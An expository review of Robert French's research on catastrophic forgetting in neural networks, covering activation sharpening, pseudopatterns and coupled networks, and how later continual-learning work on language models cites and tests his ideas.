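# Robert French's work on catastrophic forgetting and its influence on continual learning

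## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what is French cited for?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. Psychologists drew attention to it around 1990 in small experimental networks. It remains a problem in 2026 for large language models, because further training on a new kind of text can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Continual learning means learning tasks one after another without losing the earlier ones, and the term also refers to the research field that studies how to do this.

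Robert M. French is a cognitive scientist and emeritus research director at the CNRS, the French national research centre. He began working on the problem in 1991. According to his curriculum vitae (French, 2023), he took degrees in mathematics, spent almost ten years as a freelance translator in Paris, and then wrote a doctoral thesis in computer science on a program that makes analogies. He also published on the Turing test, how infants form categories, and bilingual memory. In 2022 he returned to continual learning as co-author of a conference paper.

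### One set of weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. An input passes through one or more layers of hidden units to produce an answer. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights. Each weight contributes to many answers, unlike a cell in a lookup table, which holds a single fact. This sharing allows the network to respond sensibly to new or damaged inputs, but it also means that changing a weight to adjust one answer can alter others.

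Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few examples. Engineers normally shuffle the examples first, so that every stage of training includes examples of every kind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that this works because training on interleaved data from several tasks can optimise the weights for all the tasks jointly. If the tasks come in sequence, the steps taken during the second task depend only on the error on that task, and the procedure does not measure the decline in performance on the first.

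A toy network with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the first lesson is that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Training from zero weights ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The second lesson is that (1, 0) should give 0. Training on this lesson alone changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and w₁ falls to 0. The output for (1, 1) has now dropped from 1 to 0.5. Yet the weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 satisfy both lessons, and training on the two in alternation would have reached them.

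### The addition experiment

French did not discover catastrophic forgetting. In a 1999 review article, he credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) and Roger Ratcliff (1990) with bringing it to researchers' attention.

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums, 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, without further practice on the ones. By French's account, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials and to 1% after five more. By 15 trials, the network answered none of the ones correctly. French lists 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 in both sets, so if the count of zero includes them, the network was failing even on two sums it was still practising.

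Some interference was expected, since new learning disturbs old learning in people too. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first pairs fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a second experiment closer to this design, and their network again lost the old material abruptly. Ratcliff found the same in networks of various types with inputs of different sizes, which made it unlikely that the addition result was peculiar to one design.

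Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with two million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely as the network learned each new one.

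### Two ways to measure the loss

McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff, used what French calls an exact recognition measure. The experimenter presents an old input and checks whether every output unit comes within 0.5 of its correct value. If any unit misses, the pattern counts as forgotten. The test is strict, so a network that scores zero may still retain traces of the old training.

The savings measure tests whether a network retains a trace of what it seems to have forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced it to the field in 1989, adapting a method Hermann Ebbinghaus had used to study human memory in the nineteenth century. They retrained the network on the old material and recorded how long it took to relearn it. Networks that had completely failed the exact test could often relearn the material very quickly. Later work found that forgetting is not always this superficial, so French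 recommended no single measure and noted that most discussions by then used both the exact test and savings. In the early 1990s, savings was the preferred measure, at least in French's circle. He reports in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, that all three speakers used it.

The choice of measure matters when comparing old results with new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues test performance on the old tasks, and Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Both measures are closer to exact recognition than to savings. A model that scores badly on such a test might still recover after a little retraining, which the score doesn't measure.

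### The argument of the 1999 review

French's review starts from the fact that a network's shared weights let it generalise and cope with poor input, but are also the root cause of its forgetting. Giving each memory its own weights cures the forgetting but removes much of what made the network useful.

French presents this as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, the problem of building a system that can take in new information without being seriously disrupted by it. The term was not his. He refers to work by Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter in the 1980s, and had himself preferred "sensitivity–stability" in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997). The dilemma applies to any memory, including human memory, but the networks of 1989 were unusual in how badly new learning disrupted what they had already learned.

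To explain why, French treats each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. Learning the first set of patterns brings the network to one point, and learning the second moves it to another. The forgetting is catastrophic if the new point is useless for the first set. French believed that the space has "weight cliffs", where even a small step ruins earlier learning. His evidence was a 1990 study by Kolen and Pollack, who trained a tiny network on a simple logic problem from 40,000 combinations of starting weights. They found that very small differences in the starting weights had immense effects on training time. This is indirect support at best, because Kolen and Pollack measured how long learning took, and French inferred from this what would happen to old knowledge.

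French compares networks with living memory throughout the article. He holds that a plausible model of human cognition should forget gradually, because people usually do. He was less sure about other animals. Drawing on research by André Ferrara, he describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, so by the savings measure they had retained nothing. Rats that had first learned the two delays together could later switch between them rapidly. French thought a standard network would behave in almost exactly this way. Because rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, the result fits less well with an explanation he discusses in the same article, that higher mammals avoid catastrophic forgetting because these two structures do separate jobs.

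Much of the review surveys remedies. Most of the early ones reduced the overlap between internal representations, the patterns of activity that different inputs produce in the hidden units. Another group used rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or substitutes for them, into training on new ones. French notes that sparse representations, in which only a few units are active at once, reduced forgetting in some domains but made the network worse at generalising and at telling patterns apart. He also cites a warning from Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) about the opposite failure, "catastrophic remembering", in which a network that has learned to reproduce a great many patterns may end up copying any input. Since accurate copying is the sign that a pattern is familiar, the network can then no longer distinguish old patterns from new ones.

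French concludes that one possible solution is to have two separate but permanently interacting areas, one for new information and one for long-term storage. He says it is "far from obvious" that this is the only solution, and he lists as an open question whether the brain needs such an arrangement.

Four claims stand out in the review and in French's own papers around it:

- Overlap causes forgetting. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called forgetting a "direct consequence" of overlapping representations and proposed to reduce it by reducing the overlap.
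- Old knowledge needs rehearsal. Where the original data are gone, pseudopatterns can replace them: random inputs paired with the outputs that the trained network gives.
- Two memories help. French built a pair of coupled networks in 1997, two years after the theory of complementary learning systems had proposed that the hippocampus learns quickly and trains a slowly learning neocortex.
- A network can keep an approximation of its old error surface, the function that gives the error on the old task for every setting of the weights. French published this idea with Nick Chater in 2002.

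### What later papers cite

For years the review was part of a small literature. In the third quarter of 2015, a bibliometric classification by KTH, the Swedish technical university, listed the review with 149 citations and placed it in a research cluster of only 77 publications. By then, interest in the problem had begun to return. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues had compared older and newer training methods in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgeting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* to test whether modern networks still forgot.

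The best-known method to come out of this revival is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced it, cite two of French's papers for different purposes. The 1999 review is one of four references for their definition of catastrophic forgetting, alongside McCloskey and Cohen, Ratcliff, and the 1995 paper on complementary learning systems, and any one of the four would have been enough. They cite the 2002 paper with Chater more specifically, as one of two earlier attempts to use a quadratic penalty in place of old data. They describe that approach as slow and say its applications had been limited to small models, but they treat it as a technical precursor.

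Papers can cite any of several works for catastrophic forgetting. The overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) credits McCloskey and Cohen as well as Ratcliff. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) lists the same two works in its references. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists McCloskey and Cohen and the complementary-learning-systems paper. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) lists McCloskey and Cohen and the 1995 paper in which Anthony Robins introduced pseudopatterns. Marek and colleagues cite Kirkpatrick's paper for catastrophic forgetting, which itself cited French for the definition. French's review is still cited too, for example in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026).

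Some recent papers cite French for a cause of catastrophic forgetting. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) cites his 1999 review, along with two other works, for the idea that entangled representations interfere, so that an update for one experience can disrupt the representation of another. French had made much the same argument in 1991, in an article that is less well known than the review.

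Marek and colleagues cite French's review, along with McCloskey and Cohen, as a source for the view that stability and plasticity are inherently in tension, which they dispute. They argue that the conflict depends on whether the training objective includes something that preserves old behaviour and whether the model has spare capacity. To test the role of capacity, they trained small language models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to their earlier predictions. A model first trained on 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

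That is good evidence against an unconditional trade-off, although most of their experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and added only one new task. It is weaker evidence against French because, although he traced forgetting to the same property that allows generalisation, he spent most of the review on ways around the problem and left open how close a single network could come to generalising without forgetting.

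Papers cite French less often for a method, even when it resembles one he worked on. Marek and colleagues prevent forgetting by having the model generate text like its original training data, then training it on that text alongside the new material. This method is related to pseudopatterns, but they cite neither Robins's 1995 paper nor French's 1997 one. There is also little reason to cite French for a measure of forgetting. Savings came from Hetherington and Seidenberg, and French's own measure, activation overlap, measures how much activity two internal representations share, which is a suspected cause of forgetting rather than its extent.

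Citation counts are similarly uneven among his technical papers. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), which omits the 1999 review, listed 119 citations for the 1997 paper on coupled networks and 85 for a 1992 paper on overlap as of 1 February 2024. It listed 27 for the paper with Chater, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had named as a precursor.

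## Does overlap between internal representations explain forgetting?

French claimed in 1991 that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between distributed representations, in which many hidden units help represent each input. Two representations overlap when the same units are active in both.

French wanted "semi-distributed" representations, spread over enough units for the network to generalise but not over so many that each item disturbs all the others. He pointed to existing memory models that had them, such as ALCOVE, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to its own position. When the range of each unit was widened, the representations overlapped more and interference increased.

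### Activation overlap and activation sharpening

To calculate activation overlap, French took the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaged these values. For the representations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3. He suggested that two representations interfere in direct proportion to their overlap. If the overlap is zero, as with (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the network can produce both outputs without interference.

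Overlap matters because backpropagation, the standard training method, changes the weight between a hidden unit and an output unit in proportion to the hidden unit's activation. At an activation of 0.05, the weight changes a twentieth as much as at an activation of 1. If a hidden unit is nearly inactive for a new item, its weights therefore barely change, and neither does their contribution to older items. Learning the new item seriously damages an older one only where a unit is highly active for both.

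French's remedy, activation sharpening, pushes the network towards representations with a few very active units and many quiet ones. Each training cycle has four steps:

1. Present an input and record the activations of the hidden units.
2. Raise the activations of the k most active units slightly and lower the rest.
3. Treat the difference between the recorded and the adjusted activations as an error, and change the weights between input and hidden layer to reduce it.
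4. Send the input through the whole network again and train on the output error as usual.

The adjustment in step 2 uses a sharpening factor, α:

- for the k most active units, A_new = A_old + α(1 − A_old)
- for all other units, A_new = A_old − αA_old

French set α to 0.2, which raises a favoured unit's activation from 0.6 to 0.68 and lowers an unfavoured unit's from 0.5 to 0.4. Sharpening continues after the network has learned an item. French hoped this would also correct a second fault, that a standard network forgets an association just as quickly after 1,000 training cycles as after 100.

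French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He picked one of the original eleven and counted the cycles needed to relearn it. Over twenty runs, the average was 330 cycles with standard training, 81 with one unit sharpened, 53 with two and 175 with three. With four or five units sharpened, relearning took about as long as with standard training (326 and 346 cycles), and with more it took longer. Activation overlap followed broadly the same pattern. Because French stopped every run at 500 cycles, the averages for the slower conditions may be too low.

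French tentatively proposed using the smallest number of active units that allows more distinct combinations than there are inputs. With eight units, there are eight ways to choose one and 28 ways to choose two. For eleven associations, the rule therefore gives two active units, the number that worked best in his network.

Sharpening preserved a trace of the old item that made retraining quick, as the savings measure shows, but the network still could not produce the old answer without retraining. When French first presented the item again, the network "invariably did very badly", and the largest error at any output unit was almost always above 0.95.

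### The correction of 1994

The method performed poorly on a larger data set. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, French (1994) used the 1984 voting records of members of the US Congress. A network with ten hidden units learned to assign 50 members to their parties from their votes on 16 issues. French then invented ten "mavericks", who voted with one party on six key issues but declared themselves members of the other. After learning the mavericks, the network had completely forgotten the original 50. Networks with sparse representations took longer than a standard network to relearn the original members. Sharpening four units only reduced the retraining time to that of the standard network.

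After two-unit sharpening, French found low average overlap between the hidden-layer representations of Democrats and Republicans, because most units were inactive for both. The same few units were active for both parties, so changing their weights disturbed both at once, and few other active units could compensate. Average overlap can be low even when two representations are identical. If both have activations of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same two units and zero on the other eight, their activation overlap is only 0.17.

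French concluded that separation between representations had actually caused the earlier improvement. Well-separated representations have low overlap, but the reverse is not necessarily true. This conclusion substantially changes the 1991 claim. French says that separation predicts forgetting very well, but the paper omits the supporting analysis, so the conclusion rests on less evidence than one would like.

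His new method, context biasing, aims for representations that are well separated and also use most of the hidden layer. The network keeps a record of the previous item's target output and hidden representation. After ordinary training on a new item, the method compares each hidden unit's activation with its previous value and moves it further away:

- if A_new ≥ A_previous, A_new becomes A_new + αβ(1 − A_new)
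- if A_new < A_previous, A_new becomes (1 − αβ)A_new

Here α is the proportion of output bits in which the two targets differ, not the sharpening factor, and β is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.5. The network then adjusts its input weights to fit the new activations, as in sharpening. If the targets differ completely and β is 0.2, a unit at 0.6 moves to 0.68 when its previous value was lower, and to 0.48 when it was higher.

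On the voting records, context biasing cut relearning time by more than half compared with standard training. In a preliminary experiment, French presented all the Republicans before all the Democrats and obtained similar relearning times. This is surprising because the network had a single output unit for party, so α was zero for two consecutive members of the same party and the rule could have an effect only where the two blocks met.

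French also described drawbacks of sparseness. If only one of ten hidden units may be active at a time, the layer has ten usable representations, so a network that has to learn fifteen categories will have difficulty or fail. He also described a network with three hidden units and five output units that learns three patterns, each using one hidden unit and one output unit. The other two output units stop responding to the input, so the network can no longer tell apart some new inputs that a standard network would distinguish.

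French reported that Stephan Lewandowsky argued at the 1993 workshop that sharpening reduces forgetting without harming generalisation. French replied in the 1994 paper that Lewandowsky and his colleagues had looked at the overall level of output activity, which can stay the same while the pattern changes radically. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French's 1999 review, softened his claim about overlap, describing forgetting as "largely a consequence" of it.

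### Tests on later networks

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared activation overlap with other measures of forgetting. They trained small networks with four optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. On images of handwritten digits, networks trained with RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the old task, and those trained with SGD relearned it fastest. Yet RMSProp produced the second-highest activation overlap, behind Adam. SGD with momentum produced very little overlap but still did worse than RMSProp on both retention and relearning. They concluded that overlap alone cannot be what causes forgetting, and advised against using it as the only measure.

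The result counts against the simple proportionality French suggested in 1991, but it is not an exact test because Ashley and colleagues replaced the smaller of the two activations with their product. This changes the overlap in French's example from 0.3 to 0.24. They also addressed only his 1991 paper and did not measure separation, although French had found in 1994 that low average overlap can accompany severe forgetting.

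In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied where in a network forgetting happens, which French could not do with networks that had a single hidden layer. They trained deep image classifiers on five categories and then on five others. Representations in the lowest layers, nearest the input, barely changed during the second task, while those in the highest layers, nearest the output, changed a great deal. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from before the second task significantly raised accuracy on the first task. Resetting the same number of the lowest layers helped much less.

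Forgetting was worst when the similarity between tasks was intermediate. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when its next task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But if the first task included both animals and objects, learning a second object task harmed the old object categories more than the animal ones. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that training on both led the network to represent animals and objects differently, whereas training on objects alone did not.

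They derived this from a simplified network whose hidden features stay fixed after the first task, so that only the output weights change. For an old input x, one training step changes the output by at most

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖

where η is the learning rate, Θ(x) measures the overlap between the features of x and those of the new training inputs, and ∂L/∂f measures how strongly the error on the new task pushes the outputs to change. With no overlap, there is no forgetting. But overlap is not enough. If the second task is identical to the first, overlap is at its greatest, yet further training does no harm because it pushes the outputs towards the same answers as before.

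French had made a similar claim at a workshop in 1993, where he said that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error. This version of his account fits the later evidence better than his better-known statement from 1991.

Reducing overlap is one way to prevent forgetting, but it isn't necessary, because training can instead restrict the direction in which the weights move. In the two-weight network described earlier, the first lesson leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5), and the second lesson damages the first because both inputs use w₁. Suppose training may move the weights only at right angles to the first input, (1, 1), so that any fall in w₁ comes with an equal rise in w₂. The output for (1, 1) then stays at 1, and learning that (1, 0) should give 0 takes the weights to (0, 1), which satisfies both lessons even though the inputs overlap as much as before. Ramasesh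 and colleagues note that weight orthogonalisation, a method of this type, can tolerate arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers.

### Sparse updates in language models

Recent work on language models has returned to the idea that new learning should change only a few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) start from much the same view as French, that forgetting is hard to prevent because all tasks share the same trainable parameters. They replaced part of one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a small number of these slots for each word or word fragment.

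To teach the model a fact, they counted how often it read each slot while processing the training text and compared this with how often it read the slot while processing ordinary text. They then updated only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact. After the model had learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. The drop was 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 71% with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

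Part of the gap may come from the training procedure, since Lin and colleagues used SGD for their method and AdamW for the others. They report that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW. When they used SGD for full fine-tuning and LoRA, the models forgot less but also learned less.

The result most relevant to French is that Lin and colleagues' model forgot more when they updated every memory slot that the new text read, even though each word still read very few. It also forgot more when they updated the slots that the new text read most often, without checking whether other text used them too. Some of those slots probably serve general purposes, such as helping to predict grammar. French's finding on the voting records was closely similar, since sparse representations failed there because the same few units were active for both parties. The result supports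 his view that sharing causes interference, although Lin and colleagues measured the use of memory slots and not the overlap between hidden activations.

Later studies also found less forgetting, though learning was sometimes limited. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a model with half a billion parameters. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about a point of their starting values. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more on the exam and lost more elsewhere. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting after adding memory layers to existing models. In its experiments, full fine-tuning produced little learning and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

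### Learning from a model's own outputs

Another line of research changes the training signal instead of the representations. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a robot-control model and on a three-billion-parameter language model, which was trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning did much less damage to earlier abilities.

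Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers to the *new* task from those it would have given before. They measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. When they trained the image classifier on the correct labels that would change its answers least, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

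In the image experiment, the change in hidden activations accounted for only 52% to 55% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far activations drifted during training, whereas French's measure compares the activations for two different inputs, so this result is not evidence against French. They do not claim to know why a larger shift in answers does more damage, but they name interference between representations as one possible reason.

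The source of the training examples seems to matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept its advantage when they removed the penalty for wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own, up-to-date outputs. Supervised training caused severe forgetting when the answers were generated once, before training began, but little or none when they were regenerated periodically.

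*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple linear classifier to analyse why supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The supervised answers are all correct in meaning, but the examples favour one style of correct answer over another. In fitting that preference, the classifier can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and lose earlier predictions. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning does not favour one correct style over another and avoids this shift. Since a linear classifier has no hidden layer, a difference in hidden-layer overlap cannot explain the difference in forgetting. The two methods differ in the change that training requires. This explanation is separate from French's 1991 claim, but it fits the version in which overlap and output error act together.

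### Does pretraining remove the problem?

French's early networks began with random weights and were trained only on the few items in the experiment. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued in 1993 that this exaggerated forgetting. When they first trained a network on many items of the same kind as those it would later learn, catastrophic forgetting virtually disappeared.

French's writings contain two explanations for this. In his workshop summary, he reports Hetherington's view that prior knowledge leads the network to encode new items with less overlap. In the 1999 review, he suggests that in a regular domain new items are too similar to the old ones to conflict with them. The bound from Ramasesh and colleagues is consistent with both, since either low overlap or a small error on the new items would protect old knowledge.

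French accepted the result in 1997 but thought it depended on the new items following the regularities the network had already learned. People who know many birds can still learn that a penguin is a bird, although it has few of the usual features, and that a bat is not, although it has many. French argued that pretraining on ordinary birds would do little to help a network learn such exceptions, but he did not pretrain a network to test this.

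Large language models still forget, even though they have had far more pretraining than any model available in 1993. Lin and colleagues' model had already learned the general patterns of English, but learning 1,000 new facts erased most of its ability to answer other questions. One of those facts was that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, which a model could not predict from the patterns of English. Such facts are arbitrary, whereas French's examples were misleading, but in both cases knowing the general pattern does not supply the answer.

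Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, though they still call forgetting a persistent obstacle. More pretraining does not always help. In the experiments by Marek and colleagues described earlier, it used up a small model's spare capacity. Lin, Gupta, Shenfeld and their colleagues fine-tuned models with between half a billion and seven billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether their KL result holds for the largest models.

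## Must a network rehearse old knowledge, and does it need two memories?

Rehearsal protects old knowledge because each change to the weights has to suit the old examples as well as the new ones. But the old examples are often no longer available. In his 1997 paper on coupled networks, French gives the example of his grandfather's kitchen table. He had not seen it for twenty years and had seen thousands of other tables since, but he still remembered it vividly. He suggests that long-term memory generates approximations of old experiences, and that these preserve his memory of the table.

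### Pseudopatterns

Anthony Robins had shown in 1995 how a neural network could do something similar. After training the network, the experimenter feeds it random inputs and records its output for each one. The network then trains on these input-output pairs, called pseudopatterns, together with the new examples. Although the inputs are random, the outputs depend on the weights that hold the network's old knowledge.

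The two-weight network described earlier shows how this helps. After the first lesson, both weights are 0.5, so the random input (0.4, 0.6) gives an output of 0.5. Training on this pair along with the second lesson, that (1, 0) should give 0, leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≈ 0.83. The output for (1, 1), which should be 1, is then 0.83, compared with 0.5 without rehearsal.

The benefit depends on which random input is drawn. In this case, the input (0, 1) would have given no protection, while the original example would have given complete protection. French also noted in his 1999 review that pseudopatterns work less well than real old examples.

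### Is slow learning enough?

Also in 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems. It draws on the finding that damage to the hippocampus affects recent memories more than old ones. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little, and later reactivates it, possibly during sleep. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. The neocortex has to learn slowly so that it can average over many experiences and extract what they have in common.

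French thought this picture was "basically right" but lacked a key element. He trained a network with eight inputs, four hidden units and eight outputs to reproduce 12 simple patterns. He then taught it two new associations designed to cause as much damage as possible, mapping 11110000 to 00001111 and the reverse. He tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001, but afterwards the network never reproduced more than one of the 12 patterns exactly, and over 50 runs the overall success rate never exceeded 1%. Relearning the old patterns took as long as learning them the first time.

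The two-weight network suggests why slower training did not help. Training on the second lesson alone brings w₁ to 0, whether in a few large steps or thousands of small ones, so a lower learning rate only delays the damage.

The experiment is largely unfair, however, as an objection to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly. French attributes to them the idea that slow learning in the neocortex "will suffice" to prevent interference, but they had already said that new material must also be interleaved with old. They had tested this by taking a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and teaching it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to give the same characteristics to other animals and, to a lesser extent, to plants. When they mixed the penguin with the original examples, at the same learning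 rate, the network learned more slowly and there was hardly any interference. French describes this distinction between focused and interleaved learning earlier in his paper.

French's better point is about where the old examples come from. McClelland and his colleagues called this a key question, and suggested the outside world, reminiscence and spontaneous reactivation during sleep as sources. In their penguin simulation, they reused the original training set. Pseudopatterns offered a way to rehearse old knowledge when that set no longer exists.

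French called it an "unavoidable conclusion" that a network must continually interleave old knowledge, or an approximation of it, with new. His experiment does not establish this, because slow learning was the only alternative to rehearsal he tested. Moving the weights only at right angles to old inputs, as in the earlier example, also protects what a network has learned.

The theory no longer requires all learning in the neocortex to be slow. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes simulations in which a network that already knew about animals learned about a new one. The network learned about a bird that could fly rapidly and without disrupting existing knowledge, but learning about a bird that could swim and not fly was much slower and needed interleaving. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland concluded that learning in the neocortex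 has to be slow only when new information conflicts with existing knowledge.

Their evidence also includes an experiment in which rats took several weeks to learn which place in an arena had food for each of six flavours used as cues. The rats then learned two new flavour-place pairs after a single exposure to each. Those memories survived when researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. In an unfamiliar arena, the rats did not learn new pairs this quickly.

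This revision fits French's argument that pretraining helps only when new items follow the regularities a network has already learned. It also limits what his experiment with the 12 patterns can show, because he chose the two new associations to conflict with everything the network knew.

### French's coupled networks

French's "pseudo-recurrent" network has an early-processing area for new material and a final-storage area for old. Both receive the same inputs. The network learns each new item in four steps:

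1. The new input enters both areas. The correct answer blocks the output of final storage, and the early-processing area trains on that answer.
2. Random inputs enter both areas. There is no outside answer this time, so the output of final storage becomes the target for the early-processing area. Each random input and its target form a pseudopattern.
3. The early-processing area cycles through the new item and the pseudopatterns until it has learned them all.
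4. The weights of the early-processing area replace those of final storage. The network is then ready for the next item, with a fresh set of random inputs.

French tested this on the voting records of 20 members of Congress, ten from each party. The network learned the records one at a time and never returned to an earlier one. At the end, a network with standard training recalled about 40% of them exactly, meaning its output was within 0.2 of the correct value. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised this to 65%, and adding 50 raised it to 85%.

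Forgetting also became more gradual. With 25 pseudopatterns, the average error on the last eight members was within the 0.2 limit, and the next six were only slightly outside it. With standard training, only the last member's average error was within the limit. With too many pseudopatterns, however, the early-processing area may never learn the whole set.

French acknowledged that copying weights from one area to another was psychologically implausible. Copying also requires the two areas to be the same size. In a second version, the early-processing area therefore generates its own pseudopatterns, and the final-storage area trains on them.

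He tested this version on mushrooms instead of voting records. Final storage first learned to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The network then learned 20 similar mushrooms, each of which differed from one of the originals on at most three of 22 attributes but belonged to the opposite class. With 40 pseudopatterns in each direction, the network relearned the original mushrooms in 43 passes through the data, compared with 88 after standard training. Exact recognition rose from 49% to 78%.

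When French trained the network on measurements of cats and then of dogs, its hidden representations also became more compact as the number of pseudopatterns increased, although it had no rule like activation sharpening to make them compact. Since more pseudopatterns meant both more rehearsal and more compact representations, the experiment can't show how much the compactness reduced forgetting.

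These results also don't show that a network needs two memories. French compared his model with standard training, but not with a single network rehearsing pseudopatterns, which Robins had already shown to forget less. In the version with weight copying, final storage is just a copy of the early-processing area from before it learned the new item. A single network with a saved copy of its old weights could do the same. French's stated aim was to build a memory model with parallels in the brain, and he did not set out to prove again that pseudopatterns work.

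Ans and Rousset, also inspired by Robins, independently developed another pair of coupled networks in the same year. They described their design as having a "self-refreshing memory". Both models passed pseudopatterns between a part for new learning and a part for long-term storage.

### From random inputs to a learned generator

French recognised that random inputs might not be the best choice, and suggested that a network might gradually learn which inputs produced pseudopatterns that better reflected its stored knowledge. Twenty years later, Shin, Lee and colleagues did something similar in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017).

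Their system combines a solver, which performs the tasks, with a generator, which learns to produce inputs like those of earlier tasks. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. When a new task arrives, the generator trains on a mixture of new images and images from the previous generator. The solver trains on the new examples and on generated images labelled by the previous solver. Its training loss is

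L(θᵢ) = r E[ℓ(S(x; θᵢ), y)] + (1 − r) E[ℓ(S(x′; θᵢ), S(x′; θᵢ₋₁))]

Here S is the solver, θᵢ its weights during task i, and ℓ the error on one example. The first term measures error on new inputs x with correct answers y. The second measures error on generated inputs x′, using the old solver's answers as targets, and r sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is Robins's method with a different source of inputs.

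In one test, Shin and colleagues trained a solver on handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Without replay, it completely forgot the earlier digits. Replaying generated images worked almost as well as replaying real ones. Replaying random noise labelled by the old solver did not help, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit, so the solver's response to it carries little information about how it classifies digits.

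In another experiment, Shin and colleagues trained a series of five solvers. Only the first saw real digits, and each of the others learned from the generator and solver before it. Accuracy was 98.81% for the first and 98.56% for the fifth, so errors in the generated images had not accumulated much. These digits are easy to imitate, however. When they repeated the two-at-a-time test on photographs of house numbers, performance fell somewhat, and they acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality.

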